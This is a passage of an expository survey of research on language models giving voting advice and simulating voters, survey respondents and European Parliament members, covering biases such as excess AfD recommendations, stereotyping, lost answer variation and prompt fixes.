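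These gains were fairly easy. Gemini was given only the three issues, and the score measures nothing else, but the voters may have cared about pensions, Ukraine or the candidates. Any adviser that used the three issues sensibly would probably beat real votes by this measure. Atkinson and Saproza say that a higher score doesn't mean a voter would have been better off.

The paper is also unclear about whether Gemini could see which party each person had voted for. It lists those votes among the columns kept before the data was split into files, but elsewhere describes the model as receiving only preferences and priorities. Gemini's answers matched only about a third of the votes, so it didn't simply copy them, but if it could see them, they may have influenced some answers.

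### The extra votes for the AfD

Gemini recommended the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) to 29% of respondents. The expert model recommended the party to 19%, and about 15% of the sample had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the expert model, and hardly ever recommended the BSW, which doesn't fit neatly on a left–right scale.

Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people the expert model had matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the pro-business FDP. Most of Die Linke's missing recommendations went to the centre-left SPD. So Gemini usually identified the correct side of politics but chose the wrong party on that side.

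Atkinson and Saproza suggest several causes. One is that the AfD gets so much attention that it is better represented in the training data. Another is that Gemini places the parties differently from the experts. In the example of the invented voter, if a model placed Party A at 5 on immigration instead of 8, A's score would fall from −12 to −27, and the model would recommend the more extreme Party B even if it had no bias toward B.

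A third possibility is that Gemini favors parties that are firmly on the voter's side of an issue, even if they go further than the voter does. That would help the AfD among people who want less immigration. It should also have helped Die Linke among people who want more social services, but Gemini recommended Die Linke less often than the expert model did.

Researchers could easily check the second explanation by asking Gemini to place all seven parties on the three scales and putting those positions into the congruence formula. If the formula recommended the AfD to about 29% of respondents, Gemini's placement of the parties would be enough to explain the excess.

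### Why the German result looks better

A match of nearly 70% seems hard to reconcile with chatbots that almost never recommended the CDA to people with the CDA's views. But the two tests set very different tasks:

| | Dutch test | German study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters | Invented profiles designed to fit each party | Real survey respondents |
| Information | Positions on voting-aid statements | Position and importance on three issues |
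| Parties | 15 in parliament | 7 |
| Correct answer | The party behind the profile | The party with the highest congruence |
| Models | Four chatbots | Gemini 3 Flash |

The mix of voters probably affects these scores a good deal. If the Dutch profiles were spread evenly over the parties, missing a tiny party's voters lowered the score as much as missing a large party's. In Germany, the expert model matched only 5% of respondents with Die Linke, so Gemini could miss nearly all of them and still score well. Its match rate would probably have been lower with equal numbers of voters for all seven parties.

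The German task was also simpler. Gemini received numbers on three scales and their weights, a format well suited to the calculation in the formula, and it had fewer parties to tell apart. A real respondent can also be almost equally close to two parties, in which case choosing the wrong one does little harm.

Despite these differences, the errors were similar in both countries. One party on the right took voters from its more moderate neighbours, and one on the left took voters from smaller rivals. The effect was much weaker in Germany. Gemini recommended the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens at close to their actual shares in the sample, so the centre didn't disappear. Running the Dutch profiles through Gemini 3 Flash, with positions on the same kind of numerical scale, would show how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the format.

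Neither test used the kind of conversation in which people ask for advice. Users rarely rate their views from 1 to 11, and they may mention their job, their family or the party they usually support. Any of these details could change the answer, as a stated party did in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. Earlier chats can also affect the advice if the chatbot remembers them.

Biases in simulated votes may not carry over to advice either. Atkinson and Saproza cite a study in which an older model, GPT-3.5, predicted Germans' votes in 2017 from their social background, ideology and party loyalty. GPT-3.5 gave Die Linke too many votes, whereas Gemini recommended the party to too few people. The comparison is loose because the models and elections differ, but correcting Gemini for the bias in that simulation would have made its advice worse.

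### Ballots for people who stay at home

Some researchers have proposed using AI agents to represent citizens who don't vote, in the hope that low turnout would distort the result less. For this to work, an agent has to simulate each absent person and predict how they would have voted.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* tests how well models do this. The three researchers, from the University of Leeds, used data on 10,912 respondents to the American National Election Studies who had voted for one of the two main candidates in 2012, 2016 or 2020. They gave each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and asked each model for a vote.

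For 2020, both models got about 85% of the votes right. Claude's overall Democratic share was off by 3.1 points and Llama's by 1.4, but the errors for some groups were much larger. Both models overstated the Democratic vote among Native Americans by nearly 14 points, although the sample included only 89 of them. Claude's Democratic share was 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women, which widened the gap between women and men from roughly 5.5 points to nearly 20.

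In all three election years, both models overstated Republican support among men and among people without education beyond high school. With Claude, this produced an overall lean toward Donald Trump in 2020, the opposite of the left-wing lean that default prompts usually reveal.

The researchers had to exclude everyone who hadn't voted, because a non-voter has no real vote to compare with the prediction. The 85% figure may therefore be too optimistic for the absent citizens whom such agents would represent. Non-voters were among the groups with the largest errors in Verasight's Senate test.

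Some citizens might also want an agent to vote as they would have, while others might want it to choose the party that best fits their views. In the German study, Gemini's advice matched people's real votes in only about a third of cases, so an agent that followed it would have voted differently from them nearly two-thirds of the time.

### How the count changes the effect of errors

Agents that don't reliably reproduce individual people's votes can still, as a group, produce the same winner as those people would. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* summarises earlier work by Majumdar and colleagues, who found that AI-generated choices agreed with people's choices more consistently at the collective level than at the individual level. This held for several ways of combining ballots and for both proprietary and open models.

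Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose 60% of absent citizens prefer candidate A and 40% prefer B, and agents get 15% of the votes wrong at random. A's share becomes

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.57

Suppose 60% of voters prefer A and 40% prefer B, and a model casting their ballots gets 85% of them right. If the errors go in both directions and largely cancel out, A still wins. But if they all go from A to B, A's share falls to 45% and B wins.

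The effect of these errors depends on the voting rule. If the winner takes everything, the random errors don't change the result, but the one-sided errors reverse it. If parties get seats in proportion to their votes, A loses 3 seats in 100 from the random errors and 15 from the one-sided ones. A proportional rule therefore allows small errors to change the number of seats each party gets, but it avoids the sudden reversal near 50%.

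The share of votes cast by agents also matters. Suppose 60% of citizens vote for themselves and agents vote for the other 40%. If the agents' average is off by 3.1 points, as Claude's was for 2020, the total moves by 0.4 × 3.1, or about 1.2 points. The margin between two candidates moves by about 2.5 points, more than three times Yoon Suk Yeol's winning margin in South Korea in 2022.

Asking a model several times doesn't help much. The Leeds researchers simulated each voter five times and compared majority rule with averaging. If three of the five runs choose the Democrat, majority rule records a whole Democratic vote, while averaging records 0.6 of one. The choice of method changed no group's result by more than about 1.5 points. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of respondents, so the two methods almost always recorded the same result.

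### Attempts to correct the agents

Leaving out a trait sometimes worked better than adding instructions. The researchers removed race, gender or education from the 2020 profiles and measured the errors, in points, for the groups defined by the removed trait. Each cell shows the error with the full profile, then without the trait.

| Trait removed | Claude, largest error | Claude, average error | Llama, largest error | Llama, average error |
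| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 12.4 → 18.5 | 4.3 → 6.1 | 13.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 6.9 |
| Gender | 10.7 → 6.2 | 7.1 → 5.4 | 4.9 → 3.8 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Education | 10.9 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 2.1 | 6.3 → 7.2 | 3.5 → 3.4 |

Removing gender from the profile helped both models because they rely on it too heavily. When given only a person's gender, Claude assigned all the men to one candidate and all the women to the other. Adding the rest of the profile reduced this stereotyping but did not eliminate it.

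Race is different because it predicts how Americans vote much better. Without it, Claude's Democratic share among Black voters went from almost exactly right to 18.5 points too low. The proportion of correct individual votes barely changed in any of these tests, so a designer who checked only that figure would have missed both the improvement and the damage.

Generalizing from these results would be risky because they come from one American election, and the researchers needed the real votes to find out which traits to remove. They also measured each removal only by its effect on the groups defined by that trait, so it is unclear whether removing gender, for example, increases or reduces the errors for age groups.

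One fairness instruction increased Claude's largest error for any racial group from 5.1 to 14.0 points in 2012 and from 12.4 to 25.8 in 2020. It told the model to consider individual factors such as ideology, and to avoid under-representing the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. This wording implies that a community has a shared preference, so it probably encouraged the stereotype it was meant to correct.

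A longer prompt, which put individual factors and community representation in separate blocks, reduced Llama's overall error from 8.3 to 1.9 points in 2012 and from 4.7 to 0.4 in 2016. It mainly did this by making every group more Democratic, which helped because Llama had been too Republican in those years. In 2020, when Llama had no such lean, the prompt did not significantly change the largest group errors. The researchers also altered Llama's internal state directly, which raised the overall error from 1.4 to 6.6 points because nearly every vote that changed moved toward the Democrats.

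### What has happened to real voters

All these experiments measure what models would advise or how they would vote. The Dutch authority's profiles were fictitious, nobody in the German survey received Gemini's advice, and the American agents replayed past elections. There is strong evidence that some advice is distorted, at least for the systems and formats in these tests. Any claim that distorted advice has changed someone's vote is an inference, as is the German finding that advice could help people who take little interest in politics.

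Distorted advice changes a vote only if a person asks for it, gets a recommendation that doesn't suit them, and follows it when they would otherwise have chosen better. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports some survey evidence about the first step. Among Dutch people aged 18 to 34, 17.2% said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, and another 18.6% said they might. Among those aged 55 and over, 5.9% said they were likely to. These figures measure intentions, and people who do ask may already have a party in mind or may consult several sources.

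Some warnings rest on less direct evidence. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports a Danish test of several leading chatbots and concludes that people shouldn't use them for political advice. Because the researchers gave the models no special background information, the test can reveal a model's default leaning but not what the model would recommend to someone who had described their views in detail.

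The clearest problems with publicly available tools come from Dutch municipal elections. The interior ministry's note *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026) summarises local news reports about AI-generated voting aids. Some had shown parties that didn't exist or asked about matters that municipal councils don't control. The creator of one, keus.nl, took it offline and called it an interesting experiment that still had too many flaws. Voters could have seen these errors, but the note doesn't report how many did or whether any voted differently as a result. NL Times' *voting aid* reports that the data protection authority issued a second warning in March 2026, this time that chatbots ignore local parties.

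*Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) tested a chatbot that looks up party positions before it answers. The tool increased people's knowledge of those positions but didn't change how they rated the parties. This result may not apply to a general chatbot that tells someone to vote for the PVV. Researchers could measure that effect by randomly assigning undecided voters to a chatbot's recommendation, a conventional voting aid or no advice, and asking afterwards how they voted.

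The Dutch authority wants developers to stop general chatbots from giving voting advice at all. Developers have said they take steps to do this, but the authority found that these often fail. Atkinson and Saproza also found that the models they tried would usually recommend a party when pressed. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, takes a different view. He told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people should ask chatbots about the parties rather than for a recommendation. Wahl.Chat, a German chatbot, works roughly this way. It answers from party manifestos and tells users when it can't find a party's position. Voters then compare the parties themselves, which is the step the Dutch chatbots got wrong.

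## Surveys and parliamentary votes: rewording questions and reasoning first

Kang's revised prompt for South Korea and the shortened American personas both changed the description of the voter. Researchers can also keep the description and reword the question, or have the model write out its reasons before it answers. Both changes are easy to make and need no new data about real people. However, they reduce some distortions more than others, and the gains are less dependable than the average scores suggest.

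### Answers that sound good

People sometimes give a survey answer that makes them look kind or fair instead of the one they believe. Researchers call this social desirability bias, and language models do something similar. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested four prompt changes that might reduce it.

They created 5,441 profiles, to match the number of respondents in their data from the 2020 American National Election Studies. Each profile includes a person's race, age, gender, ideology, party, church attendance, interest in politics and whether they like to discuss it. Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini) answered ten questions on topics such as refugees, same-sex marriage, guns and health insurance.

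The researchers drew each trait separately, so an agent's party doesn't depend on its ideology. Some agents are extremely conservative and also strong Democrats, which is rare in real life. This makes the results for ideological groups rougher than the overall ones.

The third-person rewording asks how "this respondent" would answer, instead of asking the model directly for an opinion. On four of the ten questions, it also changes other wording, for example by removing loaded terms. The reversed version asks about the opposite claim, such as whether the model agrees that climate change is unrelated to severe weather. The researchers could reverse only six questions. The other two changes keep the question as it is and add an instruction before the profile. One tells the model that it values logic and evidence, and the other asks for sincerity and promises that nobody will judge the answers.

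### Measuring the error and its direction

The study's main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of answers:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

P is the share of real people who choose an option, Q is the share of agents who choose it, and M is the average of P and Q. The sums run over all the options. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of answers are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. If real moderates split 50–50 and the agents split 97–3, it is 0.24.

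It would also be 0.24 if the agents split 3–97, so the researchers added a measure of direction. Five annotators picked the answer to each question that would make a person look best. They agreed on nine of the ten questions, all except the one about the economy. For most questions the signed gap is then

Gap = share of agents choosing the approved answer − share of real people choosing it

For questions with a scale, it compares average positions instead. On health insurance, the approved answer is that the government should spend more to help people pay for it. Llama 8B's gap of 0.42 means its agents chose this answer 42 percentage points more often than real people did.

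Chapala and colleagues count a change as reducing the bias only if the gap was positive to begin with and both the gap and the divergence fall. They need both measures because one can fall while the other rises. On the income inequality question, the third-person rewording narrowed GPT-4.1-mini's gap by 0.043 but raised its divergence by 0.047. The agents chose the approved answer less often, but their answers as a whole looked less like real people's.

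A positive gap can have causes other than social desirability bias. On all nine questions, real liberals chose the approved answer more often than real conservatives did, so a shift to the left would also produce a positive gap. Lost variation can produce one too. On the question about drug addiction, 79% of liberals and 62% of conservatives chose the approved answer, while nearly all of GPT-4.1-mini's agents did. A model that always gave the most common answer would produce the same result, regardless of its political leaning.

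### What the four changes did

Before any change, all three models favoured the approved answers, with average gaps of 0.22 for Llama 8B, 0.12 for Llama 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. The table uses the average size of the gap, ignoring direction. Each cell gives the divergence, then the gap, and every row after the first shows the change from the starting level. The reversed version has its own starting level because it covers only six questions. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant across questions.

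| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (starting level) | 0.172, 0.314 | 0.141, 0.178 | 0.078, 0.198 |
| Third-person rewording | −0.026, −0.065* | +0.005, +0.043 | −0.019, −0.050 |
| Third person with no other edits | −0.039*, −0.064* | +0.028, +0.029 | −0.017, −0.043* |
| Reversed question | +0.026, +0.012 | +0.121, +0.157 | +0.146, +0.114 |
| Analytical thinking | +0.009, −0.051 | +0.015, −0.018 | +0.042*, +0.042* |
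| Sincerity | −0.003, −0.043 | +0.007, +0.020 | +0.043*, +0.065* |

The third-person rewording worked best. It removed about a fifth of the gap for Llama 8B and a quarter for GPT-4.1-mini, mostly through the switch to the third person. Most of the shift toward approved answers therefore remains in both models.

On several questions, Llama 70B's agents instead chose both extremes too often and avoided answers such as "no change". Rewording sometimes made their answers more extreme. For example, they already supported same-sex marriage less often than real people did, and the third-person version made them oppose it more.

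The poor average for reversed questions comes largely from one item. The original asks about a household where the man works and the woman looks after the home, and the reversed version asks about a couple who share both roles. These aren't opposites, since a person can approve of both, and reversal widened the gap on this item enormously. Without this item, reversal would have narrowed the average gap by 0.074 for Llama 8B and 0.042 for GPT-4.1-mini, but still widened it slightly for Llama 70B. Reversal may be worth testing again with better questions.

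Asking GPT-4.1-mini to be analytical or sincere made its answers worse on both measures. Both instructions also often further reduced the variation in its answers. Chapala and colleagues suggest that a promise not to judge may draw attention to judgment, but they didn't test this.

They also do not know why wording the question in the third person helps. It may give the model fewer signs of being evaluated, or make its answers less likely to follow the asker's views. The model may also switch from playing a character to predicting what such a person would say. Törnberg and Schimmel varied the asker's stated politics for ordinary questions. Doing the same under both wordings could show whether agreeing with the asker is part of the explanation.

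### Why the gains may not carry over

With thousands of agents per question, even tiny changes on a single question are statistically significant. But a pollster who wants to know whether a rewording will help on the next question has only the study's nine questions to go on, and the effect varies a lot among them. With GPT-4.1-mini, the third-person rewording narrowed the gap by 0.158 on racial diversity and widened it by 0.035 on health insurance. Adding more agents would not make a prediction for a tenth question any more certain.

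For GPT-4.1-mini, the full rewording gives an average improvement of 0.050 but doesn't pass the test. The third person alone gives a smaller improvement of 0.043, which passes because the effect was more consistent.

The results seem stable for a given question. With GPT-4.1-mini, the rewording reduced the bias on the same four of eight questions in the 2020 and 2024 surveys: climate change, racial diversity, drug addiction and same-sex marriage. In a separate test on the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, the rewording succeeded in all three countries on only two of the eight questions with an approved answer. A designer can't assume it will work on a new question without checking it against some real answers.

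### Moderates beside liberals and conservatives

The study also reports changes by ideology for GPT-4.1-mini, without testing them for significance. These are the averages over the nine questions, or five and the flawed household question for the reversed version, again with the divergence first and the gap second:

| Prompt | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third-person rewording | +0.007, +0.014 | −0.026, −0.016 | −0.036, −0.100 |
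| Reversed question | +0.160, +0.173 | +0.134, +0.117 | +0.214, +0.201 |
| Analytical thinking | +0.021, +0.018 | +0.038, +0.033 | +0.087, +0.059 |
| Sincerity | +0.019, +0.019 | +0.050, +0.054 | +0.077, +0.106 |

The rewording narrowed the gap much more for conservatives than for moderates. For moderates, the gap narrowed on average only because of the question about refugees, where it fell by 0.182. Over the other eight questions, it widened by about 0.005 on average, with increases on guns, climate change and health insurance.

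Simulated moderates did need correcting. With the original prompt, they chose the approved answer at least as often as real moderates on six of the nine questions, including those on refugees, income inequality and same-sex marriage. They leaned in the same direction as in South Korea, although these prompts state that the person is a moderate. Every other group, from extreme liberals to extreme conservatives, showed the same lean.

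Part of the conservatives' error may come from how the researchers built the profiles. They assigned party independently of ideology, so the simulated conservatives include the same share of Democrats as the whole sample, which would move their answers to the left. The same flaw should have moved the simulated liberals' answers to the right, but they also favoured the approved answers, so the profiles can't explain the whole lean.

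### Averages that hide lost variation

Lam, Voo and Ma found in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) that the loss of variation is still severe in GPT-5.4, a much newer model. For each of 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey, they built a persona from 14 traits and simulated the person 30 times. The agents answered 27 questions about immigration and ethics.

The simulated averages were off by about 0.4 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average), which is a moderate error. But the agents' answers were less spread out than people's on every question, with a standard deviation that was on average only about 24% of the real one. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so on a question with 24% of the real standard deviation, the agents' answers have only about 6% of the real variance.

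On each of eight questions, all the agents gave the same answer. Asked how justifiable benefit fraud is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), real Singaporeans averaged 2.5, with a standard deviation of 2.2, while every agent answered 1. The agents' spread was most realistic on homosexuality, where their standard deviation was about 70% of the real one.

Lam and colleagues gave the model a questionnaire either a few questions at a time, starting afresh after each batch, or all at once. Asking everything at once reduced the average error on immigration from 0.60 to 0.47 standard deviations, mostly because the agents' views of immigration became less favourable. But it did not restore the lost variation, as the agents' answers kept 23% of the real spread, compared with 24% when the questions came in batches.

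Sampling more randomly doesn't seem to restore much variation either. When Chapala and colleagues raised GPT-4.1-mini's temperature from 0 (no randomness) to 1, the divergence fell only from 0.089 to 0.078.

### Exaggerated groups, interviews and names

Chen and colleagues also examined how models' exaggeration of group differences would affect a decision about which group to target. The simulated answers made these differences two to four times too large and led to the wrong choice in 50–72% of cases. A campaign that chose its audience this way could waste most of its effort.

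They also compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common real answer among people with the same demographics. On American attitudes, the best models only matched the table. On questions about values in 63 countries, all four models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Asking for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice didn't solve the problem.

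The way a prompt introduces a person may affect these stereotypes. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested several formats on five open models and 15 demographic groups. Interview-style prompts present a person's traits as answers to an interviewer's questions instead of starting with "You are". Name-based prompts suggest a person's background through a name. Both can reduce stereotyping and bring the answers closer to those of real people. The small OLMo-2-7B did better than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

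Unlike the cut-down American personas, this remedy for exaggeration doesn't require removing the survey's information about a person's politics. But the groups were demographic, so the study doesn't show whether an interview format would make personas with a party label less extreme or moderate personas more realistic. A name that suggests a woman of a certain ethnic background may also suggest an age and social class, which a designer might not want.

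Traits other than party and ideology may matter little for political questions. When Chapala and colleagues removed ideology from GPT-4.1-mini's profiles, the divergence between simulated and real answers rose only from 0.090 to 0.098. Removing party as well left six traits and raised the divergence to 0.186, about twice that of the full profile. The model reproduced many of the real differences between ideological and party groups, but almost none of those between racial or age groups. This doesn't rule out exaggeration, because a model can produce large differences between groups that don't match the real ones.

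### Voting as members of the European Parliament

Politicians are a useful test case because their votes are public. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) simulated 710 members on 47 major votes from 2024, with 27,770 individual votes to predict. It used two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models, all now old.

The persona was either a summary of the politician's Wikipedia article or a list of traits, including name, country, national party and European group. To explain each proposal, the prompt included the speeches that the groups' representatives gave in the debate, in random order and with the names of people and parties hidden. The model then voted for or against the proposal, or abstained.

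The researchers scored the predictions with F1. For each kind of vote, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of the real votes that the model correctly predicted. They averaged the scores, giving more weight to the more common kinds of vote. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so a program that always answered "for" would score 0.666. The best simulation, Llama 70B with a list of traits and written reasons, scored 0.793.

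These are that model's scores by group, roughly from left to right:

| Group | Always "for" | Model, direct answer | Model, reasons first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Left | 0.521 | 0.671 | 0.711 |
| Social Democrats (S&D) | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.924 |
| Greens/EFA | 0.768 | 0.804 | 0.867 |
| Renew (liberal centre) | 0.901 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| EPP (centre-right) | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.804 |
| ECR (conservative right) | 0.283 | 0.529 | 0.592 |
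| ID (far right) | 0.135 | 0.560 | 0.529 |
| No group | 0.413 | 0.569 | 0.596 |

The high scores in the centre are less impressive than they look, because the model barely beat the "always for" rule for the Social Democrats and only tied with it for Renew. The persona made the most difference on the right, where the model's scores were lowest. Without it, a model that supports nearly everything would get most of the far right's votes wrong.

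The party label accounts for much of the accuracy, as it does in American surveys. Llama 8B scored 0.681 with only the politician's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with every trait. Centrist politicians are a poor guide to moderate voters because Renew's members belong to parties that tell them how to vote, while a self-described moderate in a survey may have no party.

The simulation reproduced most of the disagreement within parties, with a typical variance of votes within a national party of 0.11, compared with 0.13 in reality. But although about 6% of real votes were abstentions, Llama 70B almost never abstained. Qwen 72B abstained more often, but only 13% of its abstentions were correct. Politicians often abstain for tactical reasons, such as a conflict between their national party and their European group, and the prompt contains no information about those reasons.

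### A lean to the left or a habit of saying yes

When Kreutner and colleagues removed the persona and asked the two large models to vote as ordinary assistants, both supported 43 of the 47 proposals. This put them closest to the Social Democrats and Renew, which the researchers take as further evidence of a centre-left lean.

This is weak evidence, however, because any model that tends to vote yes would resemble these two groups, whatever its politics. The scores for "always for" imply that about 94% of the Social Democrats' votes and 93% of Renew's were in favour. The debates also encouraged yes votes, since about two-thirds of the speeches supported the proposal.

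To test the influence of the speeches, the researchers had Llama 70B rewrite each one to argue the opposite, using only the information in the original. Three people checked one rewritten speech for each proposal and found that 43 of the 47 took the opposite side. Without a persona, Llama 70B then supported 32 proposals instead of 43, and Llama 8B supported 38 instead of 46. The totals for the two Qwen models didn't change.

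When Llama 70B was given personas and answered directly, without written reasons, the rewritten speeches lowered its score only from 0.772 to 0.753. Votes hardly changed for personas from the Social Democrats, Greens and Renew, but changed much more often for those from the far left, the conservative right and the far right. Kreutner and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty maintaining views that differ from their default.

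Uncertainty could explain this too. A hostile speech won't change the vote if a model is 95% sure that a Social Democrat would vote in favour, but almost any new argument might change it if the model is only 55% sure about a far-right politician. Llama 8B's results support this explanation. On a typical proposal, about 14% of its ID personas switched from against to for and about 15% switched the other way, whereas a steady pull toward the centre-left should have moved most of them in one direction. Reading the model's probabilities before and after the change would show whether the personas that switched were the uncertain ones.

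### Giving reasons before the vote

The researchers also compared prompts that asked for a direct answer with prompts that asked for reasons first. With trait-list personas, asking for reasons first raised the score from 0.772 to 0.793 for Llama 70B, from 0.687 to 0.728 for Llama 8B and from 0.773 to 0.789 for Qwen 72B. It lowered the score for Qwen 7B from 0.688 to 0.670.

These gains are modest. In a statistical test, reasoning had no significant overall effect for any of the models, but it helped the two Llama models more when the persona was a short list of traits than when it was a Wikipedia summary. Perhaps writing a few sentences about a politician's party brings out knowledge that the Wikipedia summary already supplies.

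The benefit of reasoning also depended on the political group. Reasoning improved Llama 70B's predictions for the conservative ECR from 0.529 to 0.592 but made those for the far-right ID slightly worse, from 0.560 to 0.529. Qwen 72B's predictions also improved for the ECR but barely changed for ID. So reasoning doesn't always help most when a persona is furthest from the model's default.

Giving reasons first lowered Qwen 7B's overall score but made it better at predicting abstentions and votes against. With Wikipedia personas, its share of votes in favour fell from 95% with direct answers to 84% with reasons first, and the number of abstentions it got right rose from 19 to 199. The overall score fell because the common "for" votes count most. A designer who wants realistic disagreement might still prefer to have the model give reasons first.

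Reasoning can reduce the shift toward "for" and restore some lost variation, but it doesn't do either reliably, and most abstentions are still missing. Kreutner and colleagues didn't measure exaggeration directly, and their results don't rule out that reasoning can cause it. In the South Korean simulation, a few sentences of reasoning may have turned a slight lean into a firm choice. The model can use a politician's known party to guide its reasoning, but it has much less to reason from when simulating a moderate voter with no stated party.

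### Training a model on one person's answers

Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, also had models reason before answering, but they trained the models to do it rather than relying on a prompt. They trained a separate version for each person or party, which required dozens of that person's or party's real answers. The prompt named the country but included no persona.

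During training, the model writes several pieces of reasoning for the same question, each ending in an answer. A program rewards those that end in the person's real answer, and training makes attempts that score above the average for that question more likely. The researchers usually began with a simpler stage, in which the model learned from written arguments for the person's positions. After training, they tested it on questions it hadn't seen.

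The study covered 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American survey respondents. These are the scores for the largest model, Magistral 24B, on a version of F1 that gives every answer option equal weight:

| Method | Swiss candidates | German parties | American respondents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Known answers in the prompt | 66.2 | 26.2 | 19.2 |
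| First training stage only | 67.6 | 51.9 | 39.2 |
| Both training stages | 70.7 | 53.2 | 45.4 |

Most of the improvement for the German parties and the American respondents came from the first stage. The second stage, rewarded reasoning, added between 1 and 6 points in the three datasets. It didn't always help, though, and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the American respondents from 42.8 to 40.7. Scores for the Americans are low even though the model had seen 67 of each person's answers.

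Training also changed the direction of the error. The researchers mapped the Swiss candidates and their agents on two axes, left to right and liberal to conservative. They describe the agents as moving toward the centre-right, whereas earlier studies found a left-libertarian lean. On average, though, they found no clear bias between left and right, and the clearer trend was from liberal toward conservative.

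Random errors could account for some of this. Suppose a candidate takes the liberal side on every yes-or-no question and the agent gets 30% of them wrong. The agent then takes the liberal side 70% of the time and the conservative side 30%, which leaves it only 40% as far from the centre as the candidate. If more of the 18 candidates were liberal than conservative, such errors would make the agents look more conservative on average even if the model had no conservative bias. For a candidate in the middle, random errors would mostly cancel out, so an agent could have the right position on the map while getting many individual answers wrong.
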